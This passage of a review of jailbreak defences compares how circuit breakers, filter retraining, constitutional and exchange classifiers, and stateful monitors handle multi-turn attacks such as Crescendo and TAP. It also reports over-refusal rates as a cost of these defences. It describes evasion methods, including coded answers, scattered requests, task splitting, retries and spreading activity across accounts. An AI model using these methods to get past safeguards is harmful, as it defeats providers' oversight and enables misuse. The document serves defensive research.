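Supervised fine-tuning reduced Crescendo's success rate by about three quarters without any Crescendo examples, but the same model also refused more than a third of the harmless requests, about four times as many as before. A model that refuses almost anything sensitive will resist every strategy, so this apparently strong transfer is little evidence that the model has learned to recognise attacks. Lu and colleagues make the same objection to the methods they compare.

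Their own method, X-Boundary, is a modified circuit breaker. Ordinary circuit breakers often disturb the activations for harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as how a drug affects the body, because those activations lie close to the ones for harmful answers. X-Boundary adds 500 such questions with helpful answers to the training data, and a loss that pushes the activations for refusals away from those for the helpful answers. On Llama 3 8B, this kept nearly all of the protection and cut the average rate of wrongful refusals from 34.8% to 14.8%.

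### How much of the protection transfers

Lu and colleagues also built up their method one step at a time on Qwen2.5 7B, which shows what the dialogues contribute. The last column is again an average over the four collections of harmless questions.

| Training data and method | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
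| Circuit breakers, single prompts only | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 12.4% |
| ActorAttack dialogues added | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 31.0% |
| Harmless borderline questions added | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 11.8% |

Training on single prompts alone halved Crescendo's success rate and reduced RedQueen's by more than two thirds, a much larger benefit than Bullwinkel and colleagues found for Crescendo on Llama 3 8B. The models, judges and Crescendo settings differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Even without added defences, Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 34% in Lu and colleagues' tests, 60% in Ren and colleagues' and 64.2% in the Microsoft study. Because these baselines vary so much, only changes within one study are a reliable guide.

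The second and last rows allow the fairest comparison, because these two models refused harmless requests about equally often. ActorAttack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the model trained on the dialogues and 63.0% of the time against the other. The gaps were smaller for Crescendo (16.0% and 30.0%) and RedQueen (7.5% and 11.5%). Every Crescendo rate in the study is an even percentage, which suggests 50 attempts per model. If so, the two models differed by only seven successful Crescendo attempts, which could be due to chance.

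So the dialogues gave strong protection against the attack that produced them and perhaps a modest amount against related attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because the last row also includes the harmless questions and the extra loss, both of which may have weakened the defence slightly. All three attacks hide their purpose across several turns. Protection that carries over from ActorAttack to Crescendo, which both start from harmless related questions, may not extend to TAP's single prompts or to a plain request sent 50 times, neither of which Lu and colleagues tested.

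The same training can also fail on another kind of model. On a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, ordinary circuit breakers only reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 77.5%. X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%, and cut RedQueen's from 58.5% to 27.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their activations differently. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence will work on a new model, even against an attack the defence was trained on.

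*SafeDialBench* gives less reason to expect transfer between strategies. It describes the weaknesses that different families of attack exploit as "approximately orthogonal", meaning that a model's resistance to one family does little to predict its resistance to another. The families include role play, reversing the stated purpose of a request, and sudden changes of topic. However, this conclusion is based on comparing existing models rather than on training a model against one family and testing it on the rest. Two attacks can have very different success rates against a model, and training on one can still make the model more resistant to both.

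Developers who share this concern can train on a wider mix of attacks. *MTSA* (2025) trains an attacker model on several approaches, including role play and splitting a harmful task into smaller questions, and uses repeated rounds of attack to improve the target's safety training. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) identifies which turns contributed most to an attack's success and uses this to build training data for individual turns. That could help a model refuse at the right moment instead of rejecting the whole subject, but the paper lists a better balance between safety and helpfulness as future work. A mixed training set makes transfer harder to measure unless researchers leave whole strategies out of it.

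### Learning from one example of each attack

A developer who can't predict new strategies could respond quickly when one appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much protection a few examples of an attack provide. They used six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo and requests written in cipher. For each one, they gave a language model an example of a successful attack and had it write up to 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals.

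The best defence left the target model unchanged and used these imitations to retrain Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads the user's messages before the target does. After one example of each strategy, success rates fell by an average of 99.6% across three target models for new attacks of the same kind, and by 93.6% for altered versions. For example, the altered version of Crescendo encoded the user's messages, and the altered version of PAIR added misspellings and random characters.

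Without the imitations, the retrained filter let through an average of 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000 per strategy. Another defence, which searched for text patterns typical of each attack, also did very well on new attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. A defence that stops nearly all attacks of one form therefore may not protect well against other forms.

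Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat rose only slightly. They acknowledge that using harmless examples from WildChat in training may have helped. They also removed inappropriate content from the test requests, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter treats harmless questions on dangerous subjects, the kind that Lu and colleagues' models most often refused by mistake.

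The attacks in the test sets appear to have been fixed in advance, whereas a real PAIR or TAP attacker would keep rewriting prompts in response to the new filter's refusals. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response is a poor safeguard where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because an attack has to succeed before the defence can be updated.

The filter had seen an example of each of the six strategies before the test, so the altered versions show transfer within a strategy but not from one strategy to another. The benchmark could measure transfer between strategies with a small change, by training the filter on five strategies and testing it on the sixth. Leaving out PAIR would give a rough indication of how a filter trained on Crescendo might handle TAP. Testing repeated-question attacks would require a new test set that records the number of attempts.

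## Defences that do not need to recognise the strategy

Training a model on known attacks may not protect it against new ones. Two kinds of defence try to avoid this problem. One checks the target's answer, which has to be harmful for any strategy to succeed. The other links requests over time, because an attacker who uses TAP or repeats the same question sends many similar requests.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

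Anthropic has published the most detailed results on judging answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on this data, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

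After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If any score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Their task was to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a single strategy that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests.

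A later version was more practical. In automated tests on new jailbreaks, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. This small rise in refusals was measured on a different system from the one used in the human testing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a bug bounty in which someone found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a field.

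### Judging the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent by itself. Both methods can make the model less capable. One such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

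An exchange classifier checks the prompt first and then judges each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A coded answer is easier to recognise beside the message that set up the code. Seeing the earlier messages should also help with Crescendo, where the last message may refer to the forbidden content only as "it".

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, a probe reads the target's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

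$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A false alarm from the probe therefore usually costs some computing time and doesn't lead to a refusal.

Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but harmful and innocent exchanges can begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most suspicious, so that it could still score a harmless opening as harmless. A probe trained this way should not flag Crescendo's early turns, but should react once the answer becomes harmful. PsychoPass, by contrast, is meant to warn before that point.

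The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
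| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and every query were independent, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the reward scheme and questions changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

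Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design. Both figures may include some real attacks, since they count all refused production queries.

### Where the strategy should not matter, and where harm gets through

A classifier that recognises harmful content should work equally well whichever strategy produced it. But Anthropic's main results combine all attack methods, so they don't show how well the classifiers handle each one. The training data included generated multi-turn attacks and known jailbreak techniques, so some of the protection may depend on the classifiers having been trained on similar attacks.

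An answer classifier can enforce only the rules it is given. Cunningham and colleagues' rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop the political misinformation that Crescendo obtained from GPT-4. A provider can write more rules, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance.

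Attackers can also divide a harmful task into questions with harmless answers. Even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would then have nothing to block. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions. Against GPT-5, dividing the questions produced the right answer 45.3% of the time, or 50.6% with an improved method, compared with 13.3% for PAIR and 13.0% for Crescendo. Guessing may explain part of this gap, because the attacker's own model always gives a final answer, while a refused jailbreak produces none. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused less often, the same four methods scored between 52.7% and 65.6%.

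Divided tasks were also harder to detect from their prompts. Llama Guard 3 separated prompts with a harmful purpose from acceptable ones with an AUROC of 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for divided tasks. After training on examples of each, it reached 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for divided tasks.

### What retries do to a fixed error rate

Even a very accurate filter can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful answers, the target complies every time, and each try is independent. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful answers gets through is

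$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63.4\%.$$

The target's own refusals make the attack much harder. If the target complies on only 2% of tries, and the filter misses 1% of those answers, each try has a 0.02% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 2.0%, and the attacker would need about 5,000 tries for a 63% chance.

The filter's mistakes may not be independent either. If it catches one answer, it will probably catch others with similar wording. In the extreme case, where it either misses every answer to a request or catches them all, 100 tries work no better than one, and the chance stays at 1%. Repeating a question word for word should be closer to this extreme than TAP, which varies its prompts. TAP could even succeed more often than the formula predicts if it uses failed attempts to find what the filter misses.

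An error rate of 1% is realistic. Attacks got past Cunningham and colleagues' best probe about 1.4% of the time in a fixed collection of some 7,000 exchanges. At that rate, 100 independent tries would give a 75.6% chance of at least one success. Adding an external classifier lowered the error rate further. But an average over thousands of different exchanges doesn't show the odds for one attacker who retries a single request. The human testing doesn't show them either, because an attack that extracted only a few of the eight answers would not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

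Retries also give the provider evidence of an attack. In the first example, the filter would block an average of 99 answers for every one it missed. If the provider suspended the account after five blocked answers, the attacker would succeed only if the filter missed at least one of the first five, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$. The provider can do this only if it keeps a record of blocked answers between requests.

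### Stateful detection in image classification

A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea to protect image classifiers. Attackers can alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, but without access to the classifier's internals they often need thousands of queries to find the right alteration. Most of these queries are nearly identical pictures.

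For each account, the detector stores recent queries in a history. An encoder $E$, a neural network, turns each picture into 256 numbers, with similar pictures close together. When a new picture $x$ arrives, the detector finds the $k$ nearest pictures in the history, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and calculates the average distance:

$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x) - E(x_i)\rVert.$$

The detector raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. For example, with $k = 3$ and a threshold of 0.5, distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 average 0.2 and trigger an alarm. Distances of 0, 2 and 2.5 average 1.5, so one exact repeat among unrelated pictures does not trigger an alarm.

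Chen and colleagues used $k = 50$ and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. They ran two attacks to completion and counted the alarms. One attack needed about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms, and the other needed about 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both averaged one alarm per 51 queries. The detector clears its history after each alarm and needs 50 stored pictures to raise another, so it caught the attacks almost as fast as its design allows.

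*Blacklight* (2020) criticises clearing the history in this way because the detector then flags only a small share of an attack's queries. This matters less if the first alarm closes the account. Later attacks that evade similarity tests are a more serious problem, so *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also looks for patterns over time in the classifier's results.

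The original settings would not suit language models. TAP averaged 28.8 queries against GPT-4, so a typical attack would end before the history held 50 requests. A smaller $k$ would allow earlier alarms, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it also required a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%. The detector would then catch only closer copies, and could miss TAP's prompts, which may put the same request into very different stories.

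### Linking requests to language models

A language model's refusals can also help reveal an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks for near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied, and calls high similarity among rejected prompts a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. TAP and repeated-question attacks both fit this pattern well. The monitor would not flag most ordinary rewording, since people often rephrase questions that the model was willing to answer.

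Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that scores every prompt for harmfulness and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A language model then reads these prompts together and decides whether the user is dangerous. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The memory improved detection of both PAIR and divided tasks. The PAIR result is the closest to a test on TAP, but the researchers created each user by sampling from a collection of prompts, so the experiment did not follow one attacker's successive attempts at the same request.

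Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, compare requests across all users. Their monitor is designed for cyberattacks that an attacker divides among several AI agents. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request and its context for suspicion.
2. An encoder turns them into a vector $e$.
3. The system compares $e$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of requests and finds the closest match, $j^{*} = \arg\max_j (e \cdot c_j)$. If even this match is too weak, the request starts a new cluster.
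4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If a million requests form 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

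In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. Linking requests helped, but at that rate a service with a million harmless conversations would still interrupt 14,700 of them.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt in different sessions. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. This suggests the monitor would be more useful against TAP than against a single Crescendo conversation, although the study reports no separate test of either.

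Clustering could miss plain repetition because the clusters store exact copies only once. 50 identical questions in 50 new conversations would probably count as one piece of evidence. The ordinary monitor would still have to find the question suspicious by itself.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is designed to ignore repetition. Experts list the components that an attacker would need for a particular kind of harm, and Magnet records which of them the model has supplied to each user. It raises an alarm when a user has collected enough of them. Repeated components and refused requests add nothing to the record.

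This method is better suited to divided tasks. Judging each session separately gave an F1 score of 61.0%, a compressed history of suspicious messages gave 81.8%, and Magnet gave 84.0%, so most of the improvement came from having any memory across sessions. Like a constitution, Magnet can recognise only the kinds of harm that experts have already described.

### Storage, privacy and people who rephrase

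All these defences require the provider to keep data it could otherwise delete. Chen and colleagues note that encoded pictures take up less space than the originals, and warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. They suggest limiting the history to a fixed period or number of queries, though a patient attacker could outlast a short history.

Encoding a text request also saves space, but the vector must still reflect the request's meaning for the similarity test to work, so it reveals something about what the user asked. The methods from both teams led by Brown need the text itself, because a language model has to read it. The 2026 monitor raises a further privacy problem, since it may use one person's conversation to judge another's request. The space it needs grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

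Monitors that link requests by account become less effective when attackers spread their activity over several accounts.

False alarms are likely to affect people who rephrase a harmless question after a refusal. Chen and colleagues calculated their false-alarm rate of 0.1% from a random stream of training pictures, which doesn't represent someone who uploads ten photographs of the same dog. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used harmless coding and web conversations, but did not report results for users who retried refused questions.

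Suppose a service has a million users, and 5,000 of them receive a wrongful refusal and try three more wordings. If 100 others are attackers, a rule that flags three similar refused requests would flag 5,000 honest users and at most 100 attackers, so no more than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Requiring ten refusals would spare most of the honest users and still leave time to stop many TAP attacks, but not the shortest ones. TAP needed an average of only 12.4 queries against Gemini Pro.

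Counting a filter's alarms has the same problem. False alarms are probably concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects. If each harmless query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a user who sent 1,000 queries would have only about a 0.02% chance of triggering five, but a toxicologist could trigger five in an afternoon, especially with a classifier as prone to false alarms as the one in MultiTurnPSB. A provider could reduce the harm by sending flagged users' requests to a more accurate classifier and suspending accounts only after further evidence.

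### What each defence should catch

The table combines experimental results with inferences from each defence's design. "Inferred" means none of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

| Defence | Crescendo | TAP | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Should catch a clearly harmful answer; Gemini's filter sometimes did in manual tests | Llama Guard gave little protection to GPT-4 models (measured) | Catches most answers, but each retry is another chance to miss one (inferred) |
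| Exchange classifier | Should also catch answers that are vague without the earlier turns (inferred) | Should catch more disguised answers than an output classifier (inferred) | Has the same problem with retries (inferred) |
| Similarity test on one account's requests | Finds little in one conversation, more if the attacker repeats the attack (inferred) | Works if the encoder places different disguises close together (inferred) | Should work very well, even for exact copies (inferred) |
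| Memory of a user's most suspicious prompts | Probably weak, since most messages look harmless (inferred) | Improved detection of PAIR (measured), so it should help with TAP (inferred) | Works if the question itself looks harmful (inferred) |
| Clusters across users | Probably weak within one conversation (inferred) | Caught reused jailbreak variants (measured), so it should help with TAP (inferred) | May miss exact copies because it stores them once (inferred) |

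Stateful defences have little to link in a single Crescendo conversation, so protection depends mainly on judging the answer. Defences that use earlier turns of the same conversation, such as THRD, are an exception. An attacker who runs Crescendo ten times on the same task leaves more evidence, particularly if the conversations begin similarly or end with similar blocked answers.

Repeated questions are the easiest attack for a similarity test to detect, but they are difficult for a filter without memory. TAP is harder for a similarity test because its requests share a goal but not their wording. To measure this difficulty, a provider could run TAP, encode every prompt it sends, and compare the distances between those prompts with the distances between honest users' rewordings of refused questions.

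Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking past queries can't detect image attacks that send no queries to the protected classifier. The same limit applies to a TAP prompt developed on another company's model. Only a defence that judges the individual request or its answer can stop such an attack, but the attacker gives up the chance to retry against that defence.
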